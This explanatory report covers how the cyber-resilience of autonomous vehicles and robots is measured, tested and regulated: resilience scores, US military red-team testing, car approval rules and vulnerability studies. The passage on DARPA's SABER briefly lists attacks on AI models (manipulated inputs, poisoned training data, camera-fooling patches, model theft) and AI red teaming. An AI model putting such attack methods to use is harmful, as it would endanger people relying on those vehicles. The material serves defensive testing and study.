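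Weisman and colleagues take these sensible patterns as support for the score. The support is only moderate, because the same team wrote the simulation that produced the patterns. Ellis and colleagues left tests on a real vehicle for future work.

R also depends on when the measurement starts and stops. If the invented run lasted 600 seconds instead of 300, R would be 0.95 for the same attack. Measured over the 80 seconds when the malware was active, it would be 0.69. A score should be published with its time window, or a maker could raise it by driving for longer after the attack.

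### Three seconds without brakes

Suppose an attack completely disables a truck's brakes for three seconds of a 300-second run. If functionality means braking ability, R is 0.99, much better than the 0.90 in the earlier example. At 60 km/h, though, the truck travels 50 metres without brakes in that time.

The team's data processing would make the problem worse by hiding brief or rare disturbances. A median over 72 seconds is unaffected by any disturbance shorter than 36 seconds if the readings are otherwise steady, so the score would be 1.00. Averaging 30 runs has a similar effect, since an attack that stopped the truck completely in only one of them would lower the average by about 3%. Smoothing is reasonable for speed and fuel efficiency, which the experiment measured, but it would be unsuitable for brakes or steering.

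Combining the measurements of several functions into one score can hide the loss of a vital one. Ellis and colleagues propose a root-mean-square average, which gives √((1² + 0²)/2) ≈ 0.71 when one of two equally weighted functions is unaffected and the other is completely lost, even if the lost function is steering.

Shorter time windows help somewhat. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), who work on computer networks, warn in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* that a single total for a whole run loses information about recovery. They found that a tenth of the run was a useful interval. A 30-second interval that included three seconds without brakes would still score 0.90. Reporting the lowest value and the time spent below a safe limit would be even better.

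*A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark* (Wu and Rodriguez, 2026) reports five measures separately, and its results show why this matters. Wu and Rodriguez simulated a military vehicle that runs its equipment from a battery for 45 minutes with the engine off. The attacker made the battery seem fuller than it was, so the vehicle powered non-essential equipment for too long. Without a defence, the vehicle had to abort after 42.9 minutes.

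| Non-essential load cut after detection | Endurance (of 45 min) | Weighted cost of unserved power |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.9 min | 0.053 |
| 20% | 44.5 min | 0.022 |
| 40% | 45 min | 0.023 |
| 80% | 45 min | 0.045 |
| 100% | 45 min | 0.056 |

Anyone choosing a defence by cost score alone would pick the 20% cut, which has the lowest score but is the only defence that fails to complete the mission. The 100% cut completes the mission, but its cost score is slightly higher than that of having no defence.

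### A robot that judges whether to carry on

The truck's score describes a run after it has ended. Giaretta (2026), in *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks*, proposes rules that a robot could apply during an attack. Engineers first rate how much each device matters to each task, and to goals such as avoiding collisions: 0 for irrelevant, 1 for important and 2 for required. An intrusion detector then estimates the probability that an attacker has compromised each device. The robot adds a device to its compromised set, S, when that probability passes a threshold, which is lower for required devices. It then checks three conditions:

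- Disruption is tolerable if S contains no required device.
- Degradation is tolerable if estimated performance, ψ(S), is at or above a limit. The limit is stricter if S contains a required device.
- Mitigation is feasible if the robot can isolate, repair or replace some devices in S so that the remaining ones meet both of the other conditions.

The robot counts as resilient if disruption and degradation are both tolerable, or if mitigation is feasible. Otherwise it must stop or enter a safe state. Giaretta's example is a robot with eight cameras and four arms, of which one camera and one arm are required. It can lose two spare cameras and a spare arm and still continue. If it also loses the required camera, it can continue only if another camera takes over that role.

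Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, programmed these rules into a simulated PR2, a wheeled service robot with two arms. They attacked it with messages that stopped or slowed its wheels or arms. The robot finished its task in three of eight scenarios and halted in four, and the paper gives conflicting outcomes for the remaining one. In the hardest scenario it finished, the attack hit both a required set of wheels and an arm. The robot neutralised the attack on the wheels and finished 1.8 seconds late.

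RobResilience does not measure performance when it decides whether to continue. It calculates it from the number of compromised devices:

ψ = e^(−(a·k + b·m)),

where k is the number of required devices in S, m is the number of other devices in S, and a and b are penalties that the researchers chose. In two scenarios, the robot only had to drive to a target, and the attacker stopped both arms, which it did not need. With b = 0.04, ψ was about 0.92, above the limit of 0.72, and the robot finished. With b = 0.20, ψ was 0.67, and the robot halted. The attack was the same both times.

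The experiment therefore shows that the program follows the rules, as the team intended, but not that the rules lead to good decisions. Engineers could set better penalties using measurements like those on the truck. They could disable each device in turn, record how much performance the robot loses, and set a and b to match.

### Defences that act on their own

A defence on board a vehicle can respond much faster than people can. *REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) cites a warning from the EU's cybersecurity agency that responding to a serious attack could take days or even weeks. The paper's system for cars chooses a response in 30 milliseconds on average, even with the slowest selection method tested, though the car also needs time to detect the attack and carry out the response. The options include restarting a component, isolating it, switching to a safe mode and doing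 nothing. The system weighs the likely effects on safety, operation, cost and privacy, and can take account of the car's speed and surroundings.

Kott and Linkov warn that an added defence can give attackers another way in, interfere with other defences or disable critical software. The truck equations cannot represent a harmful defence, because they require B to be zero or more. They also exclude negative functionality, so they do not cover a hijacked truck that delivers its cargo to the attacker.

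False alarms are a particular problem for a robot that follows Giaretta's rules. The threshold is lower for required devices, so the robot needs less evidence to distrust the parts it depends on most. If it cannot replace such a part, one false alarm makes it stop. If each robot in a fleet of 3,000 had one such alarm per 1,000 hours of operation, about three healthy robots would stop every hour. An attacker who learned to trigger the alarm could stop robots without compromising any of their devices.

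Giaretta's framework does not model false alarms or missed attacks, and Imrell and colleagues set their detector to catch every attack. They also assumed that attackers could not tamper with the detector or the software that applies the rules. This is a large assumption, because a defence that can reinstall a controller's software would be very useful to an attacker who controlled that defence. Testers should therefore attack the defence as well, and include runs without attacks to count needless responses.

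### A trend from one release to the next

Red-team exercises are usually too expensive to repeat often, and *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) points out that a single exercise does not allow statistical conclusions. An automated test bed can run the same attacks after every software update. Testing one attack on one truck, with one terrain and one load, takes 15 hours if there are 30 attack runs and 30 baseline runs of 15 minutes each.

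Suppose four successive releases score 0.93, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 against a pass mark of 0.85. All four pass, but the decline gives engineers a reason to look for the cause before the fifth release. The fitted rates help them find it. If B has fallen and M has not changed, the truck is recovering more slowly, whereas a rise in M means the attack is doing damage faster.

Small differences between releases may be due to chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the average of 30 runs has a standard error of 0.03/√30 ≈ 0.0055. A difference between two releases then has to exceed about 0.015 to be distinguishable from chance. Reusing the same random driver variations for every release should lower that threshold.

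A higher score does not always mean the truck has become more resilient, because an update can also change the baseline. If normal speed drops from 60 to 50 km/h and speed under attack stays at 45, R rises from 0.75 to 0.90 although the truck copes no better with the attack. Engineers should therefore record the actual speeds alongside the ratio.

The score also depends on which attacks the testers choose, as Weisman and colleagues acknowledge. If a truck scores 0.98 against one attack and 0.60 against another, its average is 0.79 when testers use both equally and 0.94 when nine runs in ten use the milder one. A real attacker who knew both would choose the one that scores 0.60. To get a valid trend, testers have to keep the mix fixed and report each attack separately. When someone invents a new attack, testers should start a new series for it and run it on old releases too, if they still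 have them. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the latest update introduced the weakness or the truck already had it.

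## US military testing of autonomous systems under attack

The truck experiment began with the malware already in place, and the researchers chose what it would do. The US military also employs attackers who must find their own way into a system, and it considers their findings when deciding whether to buy or field that system. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires repeated cyber tests to verify that a weapon is "resilient and survivable in contested cyberspace". The directive covers only weapons, but the department recommends applying its principles to all autonomous systems.

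### From a map of the attack surface to a mission under attack

Developmental testers test a system while its engineers can still change it cheaply, and operational testers evaluate it when it is nearly finished, with its intended users operating it. The Pentagon has traditionally divided cyber testing into six stages, and operational testers run the last two.

| Stage | What happens | What it reports |
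|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Engineers work out which threats and security rules apply | Functions the mission depends on, and a test plan |
| Attack surface | Engineers map every route by which data enter or leave | The routes most worth testing |
| Cooperative vulnerability identification | Testers look for weaknesses with the developers' help | Flaws for the developers to fix |
| Adversarial developmental test | A red team attacks a realistic version of the mission | Which flaws an attacker can use, and their effect |
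| Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Operational testers examine the system on its real network | Remaining flaws, and the access each one requires |
| Adversarial assessment | A red team attacks while a military unit carries out its mission | Effect on the mission, and how well the unit detected the attack, responded and recovered |

In the cooperative stages, the system's engineers give the testers documents and passwords, which helps them find flaws quickly but does not show whether an enemy could reach those flaws. In the adversarial stages, the red team has to break in without this help while defenders try to stop it. The final assessment therefore tests people as well as software. Somebody who notices an intrusion may save the mission even if the vehicle has a serious flaw, while an operator who believes a false message may cause a well-protected vehicle to fail.

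The Pentagon's developmental test office, DTE&A, wants programmes to use the early results in making acquisition decisions, authorising a system to operate and planning the operational tests. Its guidance also calls for reports of a cyber event detailed enough for a person, or another machine, to respond during the mission.

The Navy has been testing LRASM, an anti-ship missile that uses its own sensors to find its target, in the last two stages. It ran the cooperative assessment in May 2025 and expected to run the adversarial one by the end of that year, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The Navy is also developing a version with a longer range and a communication link that works beyond the line of sight. That link gives attackers another way in, so the Navy cannot assume that the current missile's results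 apply to the new version.

### Thirteen methods and few proven techniques

The September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems lists 13 methods that can help with exploitable vulnerabilities, but does not claim that they guarantee success. The Department of Defense acknowledges that few proven test techniques exist, including for checking whether a machine can diagnose and limit an attack on itself. The guidebook lists only one technical paper for further reading on adversarial testing, a 2018 paper about generating tests for self-driving cars in simulation.

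Testing is difficult partly because hardware and software develop at different speeds. Testers may need a much faster timetable for software than for a new chassis, but a test of the chassis also depends on the software version installed that day. According to the guidebook, a system can look effective in early, highly controlled tests of its parts and then fail in realistic conditions.

The guidebook recommends continuous testing for systems that are updated often. Engineers run automated tests on each small change, try the software in simulation and on real hardware, and monitor the machines already in service. This can catch an old flaw soon after an engineer reintroduces it. But contracts may not provide for the extra testing, and the department admits that its current policy does not always support the method.

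Code isolation separates critical software, such as flight controls, from less important software, as on the rebuilt helicopter. Its main benefit to testers is saving time, because the department allows a lighter test when engineers change only non-critical code. That is reasonable if the isolation works, which testers should check by attacking it before they rely on it, and if engineers have classified each component correctly. Engineers may misclassify a route planner as non-critical because it cannot control the brakes, even though it can send the vehicle down the wrong road.

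In adversarial testing, people and software act as the enemy and repeat their attacks as they learn more about the system. The results depend on how well they predict what a real enemy would do. According to the guidebook, rival states hide their capabilities and mislead American observers, so a red team that works from intelligence reports may practise the wrong attacks. Repeated attacks also wear out the test vehicles.

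Post-acceptance testing continues while the system is in service. Red teams attack it, and logs and users' reports show how it behaves between attacks. The department argues that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. Testing in service has a continuing cost, interrupts operations and builds up sensitive data that someone could steal.

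The Pentagon already does something similar with its electronic health records system, MHS GENESIS, which is not autonomous. All the Pentagon's major medical facilities had the system by March 2024. DOT&E reports that the programme still pays for "persistent cyber operations", in which a red team works against the system over a long period.

### Deciding when a learning machine needs another test

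Directive 3000.09 also covers changes made after the first operational tests. Testers must show that an update has not degraded critical safety features and look for new "operating states", or modes of behaviour. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require testing the whole system again. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for further tests, including tests of whether it can still resist interference.

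These rules suit software that is updated in releases. A machine that learns in use changes without releases, so the Department of Defense treats its test results as describing the machine only at the time of the test. The guidebook recommends continuous, adversarial and post-acceptance testing for such machines. It does not list code isolation, presumably because isolating a learned model does not stop it from changing.

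Someone still has to decide when small changes to a learning machine add up to a new system. Testers could copy the model at fixed intervals, attack the copy with old and new inputs, and restore the last tested version if the copy does worse. The machine in the field would keep learning during the tests, so the intervals would have to be short enough that it changes little between tests.

The department does not want testing to stop machines from learning altogether. It warns that overly burdensome tests add cost and delay. It also sees a military advantage in machines that adapt, because an enemy can learn to predict a machine that never changes.

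### A false road closure, stage by stage

The guidebook's example of an autonomous system is a ground vehicle. A learned model interprets its camera images, and a rule-based navigator plans the route from a road database and live traffic updates. A third component combines their outputs and decides when to brake, steer or signal. The vehicle stops and calls a remote operator when it reaches roadworks.

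Suppose an army uses such a vehicle to deliver supplies, and an attacker sends a false traffic update over its datalink. The update reports that a bridge is closed, so the vehicle takes another road. The findings and figures in this example are invented.

Engineers begin by listing every message the vehicle receives and what it does in response. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards, can help them. For each command, they ask what would happen if it:

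- never came;
- came when it should not;
- came too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- lasted for too long or too short a time.

Asking the third question can uncover a danger that a search for forged messages would miss. An attacker who cannot forge an update might still delay a genuine one until the vehicle has passed the last safe turning. In a case the Department of Defense cites, a team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures.

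In the cooperative tests, the developers give the testers a valid key, and the testers feed false closures directly to the navigator. They find that the vehicle checks who signed an update but does not compare the reported closure with other evidence. They report the flaw, suggest a remedy and note that an attacker would need a captured radio or access to a headquarters computer.

The red team then has to get that access without help. If it succeeds, the flaw becomes urgent, but the flaw should stay on the list even if the team fails, because a later attacker may have more time. When the vehicle is nearly ready, operational testers examine it again on the army's real network. They discover that all the vehicles share one key, so an attacker could mislead the whole fleet with a single captured radio.

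In the adversarial assessment, a unit must deliver supplies within 60 minutes while the red team sends false closures.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | The vehicle accepts a false closure |
| 13 | It leaves the planned route |
| 25 | The operator notices |
| 31 | The operator restores the route |
| 78 | The supplies arrive, 18 minutes late |

The vehicle drove safely and every component worked, but the mission failed. The unit took 15 minutes to notice the attack and six more to correct the route. Since most of the delay came before the unit noticed the attack, a better warning for the operator would probably help more than a faster way to change the route.

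Suppose the unit delivers on time in all ten runs without an attack and in seven of ten with one. If the attacks had no effect, the chance that all three late deliveries fell in the attacked runs would be C(10,3)/C(20,3) = 120/1,140, or about 11%. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate under attack is 35% to 93%, so ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, although they may be all a unit can spare.

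Recording the vehicle's decisions, which the guidebook calls "cognitive instrumentation", can show why runs were late when the percentages cannot. If the logs show that in all three late runs the vehicle turned off its route because of a false closure, the false closure explains the delays.

The engineers might then require the operator to confirm any closure the vehicle has not detected with its own sensors. Testers would have to try a new attack on this remedy, such as sending so many false closures that the operator approves them without looking. In an assurance case, this possibility is a "defeater", a reason a claim might be false, and engineers have to answer it with evidence. Evidence from operators who each supervise two vehicles would no longer hold once the army gave each of them ten, even if the software stayed the same.

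### SABER and attacks on the AI itself

The false closure works without deceiving the vehicle's learned model. DARPA's *SABER* describes a programme focused on such models, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. By 2014, researchers had shown that they could manipulate an AI model if they controlled its input. Later work covered poisoned training data, physical patches that hide objects, and the theft of models. DARPA says that researchers usually test these attacks in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and it considers the security risks of AI in military operations "largely unknown".

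DARPA's SABER program aims to build an AI red team that can serve as a model, with the techniques, tools and skills to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in operational conditions. The targets are systems the military could deploy within one to three years, and the team is meant to use physical, cyber and electronic attacks. DARPA also wants the program to give the Pentagon a lasting process for AI red teaming.

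Testing several kinds of attack together is important because one attack can disable the defence against another. For example, if a pattern on the road misleads a vehicle's camera, a remote operator may notice and intervene, but not if the attacker has also jammed the radio link. Testing the camera and the link separately could miss this danger.

Battlefield conditions may make some attacks harder. A patch that fools a camera in a laboratory may fail in dust, at speed or from an unexpected angle. In the tests on commercial cars, most hiding attacks failed. But a hostile state has more time and money than a university team, so a few failed attacks would not show that a military vehicle is safe.

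SABER's exercises will be most useful if the team records how much it knew about each model, how long it prepared and how many attempts it made. A permanent red team could also repeat the attacks after each retraining, which would be more useful than any single result.

### How many systems survive, and who tests them

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, DOT&E judged six of 12 systems survivable, two partially survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Survivability also covers threats such as missiles, jamming and chemical weapons, and the figures do not separate autonomous systems from others.

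Over the previous nine years, DOT&E found 40 of 132 systems (30%) survivable. The rise to 50% may be due to chance, since six or more out of 12 systems would pass about 12% of the time if each still had a 30% chance of passing. DOT&E also judges different systems each year, so a change in the rate need not mean that any particular system has improved.

DOT&E rated the testing as fully adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partially adequate for six and inadequate for four. The limitations included networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers. A real attacker would not follow those restrictions, so a good result may partly reflect what the testers were not allowed to attack.

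There appear to be too few testers. DOT&E calls for more trained staff and red teams to meet growing demand for adversarial cyber tests, and for more expertise in radio links and in attacks that use machine learning. It also plans to study the effects of recent job cuts. In August 2025, DOT&E had too few staff to observe a test organisation's security assessment of the Pentagon's online office software.

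The shortage dates back to at least fiscal 2022. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* covers 49 assessments from that year and reports that a persistent lack of people and resources limited red teams' ability to imitate hostile states. The following year, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyber-attacks by radio had caused critical disruption to missions, and it again asked for more red-team resources. DOT&E has an interest in larger test budgets because it oversees testing, but its report of a test it could not observe is hard to dismiss as lobbying.

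Software may automate some of this testing. The Pentagon's COLE program models computer networks and suggests ways to attack them, originally to help plan US cyber operations. DOT&E reports that COLE can now import a software bill of materials, and that analysts used it to complete security assessments of two aircraft in fiscal 2025. A related project, CADAVER, is meant to use AI to find vulnerabilities in complex software. Such tools could give a small team more time for the adversarial assessment, which still requires people to observe how a tired operator responds to a false message.

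### Independent attackers and secret results

Unlike most outside researchers, government testers can attack a complete weapon on a closed range and jam or forge signals in ways that would be illegal on a public road. DOT&E reports to Congress as well as to the head of the Pentagon, which gives it some independence from the programmes it judges. In fiscal 2025, it approved 28 test strategies or master plans and rejected one because the programme lacked the resources to validate its simulations.

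This independence has limits. The Department of Defense warns that contractors may call important data proprietary and refuse to share it with government testers. A red team that cannot examine a model's training data may miss a weakness that an enemy could find by stealing the data.

Detailed results are often secret. For example, DOT&E will report on LRASM in a classified document. Secrecy makes sense because an enemy could exploit a published flaw until the military had repaired every missile. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how hard the red team tried. Companies that put similar parts in civilian vehicles miss useful lessons too, because the public finding that six of 12 systems were survivable doesn't help their engineers fix flaws.

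Independent red teams are useful even when their results are secret, because the people who can repair or delay a weapon see the findings. But the public has much less reason to be reassured by a test it cannot examine. Releasing some of the results would help both engineers and the public. The published accounts of the helicopter trials describe the red team's access, time limit and results without explaining how to carry out an attack. The military could publish the same kind of information about tests of fielded systems once it has repaired the flaws.

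## Car approval rules that require attack tests and continued monitoring

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took over a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They got in through the infotainment system, which had its own mobile internet connection, and from there reached the systems that drive the car. They could control functions including the steering, brakes and accelerator, though some of the attacks worked only at low speed (gHale, 2026, *Cloudy View of Auto’s Weak Spot*). Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*).

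The Jeep was legal to sell under the safety rules of the time, which covered brakes that wear out or fail but did not require anyone to show that an attacker could not operate the brakes through the entertainment system. American carmakers certify their own cars. In Europe and Japan, a government authority approves each type of car before it goes on sale, but that check did not cover cyber-attack either. International rules took more than five years to fill the gap.

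### A certificate for the company and an approval for the car

Much of the world takes its vehicle rules from a forum at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which first came into force in January 2021, deals with cyber-attack. It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. Pavement robots come under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead.

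The maker first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes and responsibilities it uses to find, rate and reduce risks. The certificate lasts at most three years. The maker then applies for approval of each vehicle type, a group of vehicles with the same basic electronics and external connections. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the maker may lose the type approvals that depend on it.

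Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats in seven groups, with a response to each. The carmaker must consider all of these threats and any other relevant risk.

| Threat in Annex 5 | Response |
|---|---|
| Forged messages, including satellite positions | The vehicle must verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| A break-in at the maker's servers | Security controls on the servers |
| A fake or altered software update | Secure update procedures and protected cryptographic keys |
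| Getting round the separation between networks in the car | Good practice in design and integration |
| Malicious messages on the car's internal network | Makers "should" consider measures to detect them |

Some of the listed mitigations are hard to implement. For example, a car cannot directly verify civilian GPS signals, so the maker has to find another mitigation, which the regulation allows. The list does not mention altered road signs or poisoned training data.

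Before approval, the maker must do "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures. The authority or a technical service must also test a vehicle, either independently or with the maker. The testers take a sample and concentrate on the risks that the maker rated high. The regulation does not specify how long they must try, how skilled they must be or what access they start with. They must verify that the maker has implemented the measures it documented. Six weeks of testing by a red team with the source code would satisfy that requirement, but a much shorter check that the measures are present and switched on might also satisfy it.

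After the sale, the maker must continually monitor for attacks and new vulnerabilities, using data and logs from vehicles on the road, and deal with serious ones "within a reasonable timeframe". At least once a year it must report the results to the authority and confirm that its protections still work. The authority checks the report and can order repairs or withdraw the certificate. These duties last until no vehicle of the type is still in operation, which could take decades, and a maker that goes bankrupt before then will be unable to carry them out.

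The regulation falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but not the United States or China. Each party decides which regulations to apply. In the EU, Regulation 155 became compulsory for new vehicle types on 6 July 2022 and for all newly registered vehicles on 7 July 2024, according to a presentation by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis. Cars registered before these dates can stay on the road without meeting the rules. Japan also requires both the company certificate and the type approval. The risk assessment extends to related servers and factories, according to SIP-adus (2021), a Japanese government research programme.

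### When an update reopens the approval

A maker may replace a car's software soon after an authority approves the car. Regulation 155 requires makers to report any change that affects the car's cybersecurity. The authority can then accept the change under the existing approval or carry out a further assessment, with new tests if necessary.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers all software updates. It also came into force in January 2021 and requires a second company certificate, for the system that manages these updates. Before releasing an update, the maker must determine which vehicles it suits and whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the maker must apply for an extended or new approval. The car must accept only genuine, unaltered updates and return to a working version or a safe state if installation fails.

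To keep track of this, makers give approved software an identification number, the RXSWIN. In an example from UL, a testing and certification company, the number for steering begins with "RX79" because steering comes under UN Regulation No. 79, and continues with the maker's code for that version. An inspector can compare the number in the car with the one in the approval.

The maker initially decides whether an update affects the car's approval. An update that changes the colours of the music player clearly does not, while one that lets the car steer itself round sharper bends clearly reopens the approval. A repair to a security flaw in the steering computer's networking code is harder to judge, because it should not change how the car steers, but a mistake in it could. A cautious maker might ask the authority before releasing the repair, and the cars would stay vulnerable while it waited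 for an answer.

Updates that affect a car's approval also raise a legal difficulty for cars already on the road, because type approval governs new cars, while national registration law governs cars that people already own. In 2021, Zastrow listed this as an open problem and called for countries to harmonise their laws so that makers could send such updates to registered cars.

### A threat analysis of one remote update

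Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but does not prescribe a method. Carmakers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard published in 2021. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, states in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements correspond closely to the standard. The standard lets companies choose their own rating scales. The example below applies the standard's general method, with invented scores, to a car that drives itself on motorways and receives new driving software over the mobile network.

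The analysis starts by rating the harm. Altered driving software could make the car brake or steer wrongly at speed and kill people, so the impact is severe (I = 2 on a scale from 0 to 2).

The next step is to consider the attack paths. An attacker could try to alter an update on its way to the car, but the car checks the update's digital signature and should reject it. The attacker would have a better chance of succeeding by using the maker's release system to get altered software signed as genuine. Automotive IQ's *Quantitative Analysis of Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Native OTA Pipelines for Software-Defined Vehicles* also places the greatest risk in the cloud systems that build, sign and distribute software.

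The engineers then rate how feasible this path is. They give points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need, with more points for a harder attack. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility (F = 2), 14 to 19 medium (1.5), 20 to 24 low (1), and 25 or more very low (0). The risk value, from 1 to 5, is

R = 1 + I × F.

| | Before countermeasures | With countermeasures | After a signing key leaks |
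|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Inside knowledge | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 38 | 11 |
| Feasibility, F | Medium, 1.5 | Very low, 0 | High, 2 |
| Risk value, R | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A risk value of 4 calls for countermeasures. The maker moves the signing key into protected hardware, requires two people to approve each release and sends every update to 1% of the cars first. The first two measures make the attack harder, which lowers its feasibility rating to very low. The third does not change the rating but limits the damage. In a fleet of 200,000 cars, a false update reaches 2,000 cars instead of all of them if somebody notices it during the two days the maker waits before continuing.

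For the test, the maker gives a red team an ordinary developer's login to a copy of the release system and asks it to get a harmless altered program onto a test car. The team also sends the car unsigned software and an old version with a known flaw. In another round, the testers assume the signing key has been stolen and measure how long the maker takes to notice and stop the release, to check whether two days is long enough.

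The field signal should be an event that could not happen if the rating were right. Each car can report a fingerprint of its installed software, which the maker compares with its list of releases. If a validly signed program is not on the list, somebody has used the signing key without permission. The rating is then wrong, and R rises from 1 to 5 even though the car's design has not changed. Rejected updates are a weaker signal because they show an attempted attack but also that the defence is working. An attacker who controls a car's software might falsify its report, so the maker should also log every use of the key.

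Makers also need to follow reports about other companies' products. *Considerations for Vulnerability Management in the Automotive Industry* (2026) uses both a severity score and the predicted likelihood that attackers will exploit each flaw to rank vehicle flaws. A jump in that likelihood for a component of the release system would be a good reason to repeat the analysis.

The formula multiplies impact by feasibility, so a feasibility of zero cancels any impact. This is why the potentially fatal attack in the middle column gets the lowest possible risk, 1. The impact score is also the same for one crash as for a thousand. A false update could cause crashes across the whole fleet, so a sensible maker would treat its risk as higher than 1.

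### Approving the driving system as well

Regulation 155 applies whether a person or a computer is driving. In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted separate rules for automated driving as UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

The forum adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries outside the 1958 agreement can base their own rules on. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that the draft took about ten years to finalise. Under both texts the maker has to submit a safety case, a type of assurance case. The safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global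 regulation on automated driving systems*. Authorities also audit the maker's safety management, and the maker has to show that its simulations and track tests are credible.

Once the cars are in use, the maker must report critical and significant occurrences. Officials are still working out which cyber incidents to include. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with any identified cyber threat to such a control unit. Makers would then have to report threats even before an attack succeeds. Authorities would probably also receive many more reports, and one with few specialists could miss the serious ones.

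Other details were unsettled in autumn 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks the forum's documents, lists a British paper identifying requirements that have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Investigators may be unable to work out why such a model made a mistake, which would make it hard to tell an attack from an ordinary error.

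China's cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, requires a management system, as Regulation 155 does, but also sets technical requirements for the vehicle and methods for testing them. China's automated-driving standard covers systems at Level 3, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4, where the car operates under set conditions without needing a person to take over.

| Rule | Subject | State in December 2026 |
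|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cyber-attack | In force; compulsory for all new registrations in the EU since July 2024 |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software updates | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving | Adopted by the forum; due in force in January 2027 |
| China's GB 44495-2024 | Cyber-attack | Applies to new types since January 2026; to types already approved from January 2028 |
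| China's GB 44721:2026 | Automated driving | Published; applies to new types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 |

The United States has no equivalent approval. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

### More than a third of the flaws are outside the car

Srijita Basu and her colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 vulnerabilities in automotive software reported between 2022 and September 2024. More than a third came from external apps, websites and cloud services, according to McRae's *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (2026). That share had nearly tripled since the previous decade. About 45% of the 413 were rated high severity, according to Nordqvist's *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit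 in apps and cloud services* (2026).

Similarly, *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) places 321 vulnerabilities, 49.5% of its collection, outside the vehicle, including 245 in cloud platforms. Some apps tied commands to a car's identification number without further protection, a weakness much like the missing permission check on Pudu's robot servers.

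A larger share of external flaws does not necessarily mean more external flaws. Suppose 12 of 100 flaws used to be external and the share is now 36%. External flaws may have risen from 12 to about 50 while flaws inside cars stayed at 88, or external flaws may have stayed at 12 while flaws inside cars fell to about 21. The counts also depend on where researchers look, and websites are much cheaper to examine than cars.

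Regulation 155 anticipated this problem, since servers are the first group in its threat list. But it requires the authority to test a vehicle, while for the servers the authority may see only documents. In December 2024, it emerged that location and contact data from about 800,000 electric cars made by the Volkswagen group had been open to anyone on the internet for months. The fault was in a cloud service, so testing one of the cars would probably not have revealed it. This was a data leak, not a takeover, though gHale points out that the data showed exactly where and when people drove.

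The Gothenburg team also scanned 20 collections of automotive source code and found 827 vulnerable libraries of reusable code. This does not prove that an attacker could exploit them in a car. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) separates three things a maker needs to know: whether the flaw is present in the vehicle, whether an attacker can use it despite the car's other defences, and how it would affect safety. A maker that doesn't check the second could spend months repairing flaws that attackers cannot use.

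These findings don't show whether the rules work, because the study covers the years when the EU was phasing them in and many of the products were older. A fair test would compare vehicles designed under Regulation 155 with similar ones designed without it, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Seven flaws in a network standard

The computers in most cars exchange messages over a controller area network, or CAN. A new version, CAN XL, can carry the much larger amounts of data needed for driver assistance. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports that CAN XL has seven previously unknown flaws as well as every known weakness of the older versions.

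The attacker must already control one computer on the car's internal network. The attacker could then replace messages on their way to another computer, take a chosen computer offline or send conflicting information to different systems. The researchers confirmed the flaws in commercial CAN XL hardware and demonstrated attacks on a laboratory network built to resemble a car's. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar ones on the original CAN.

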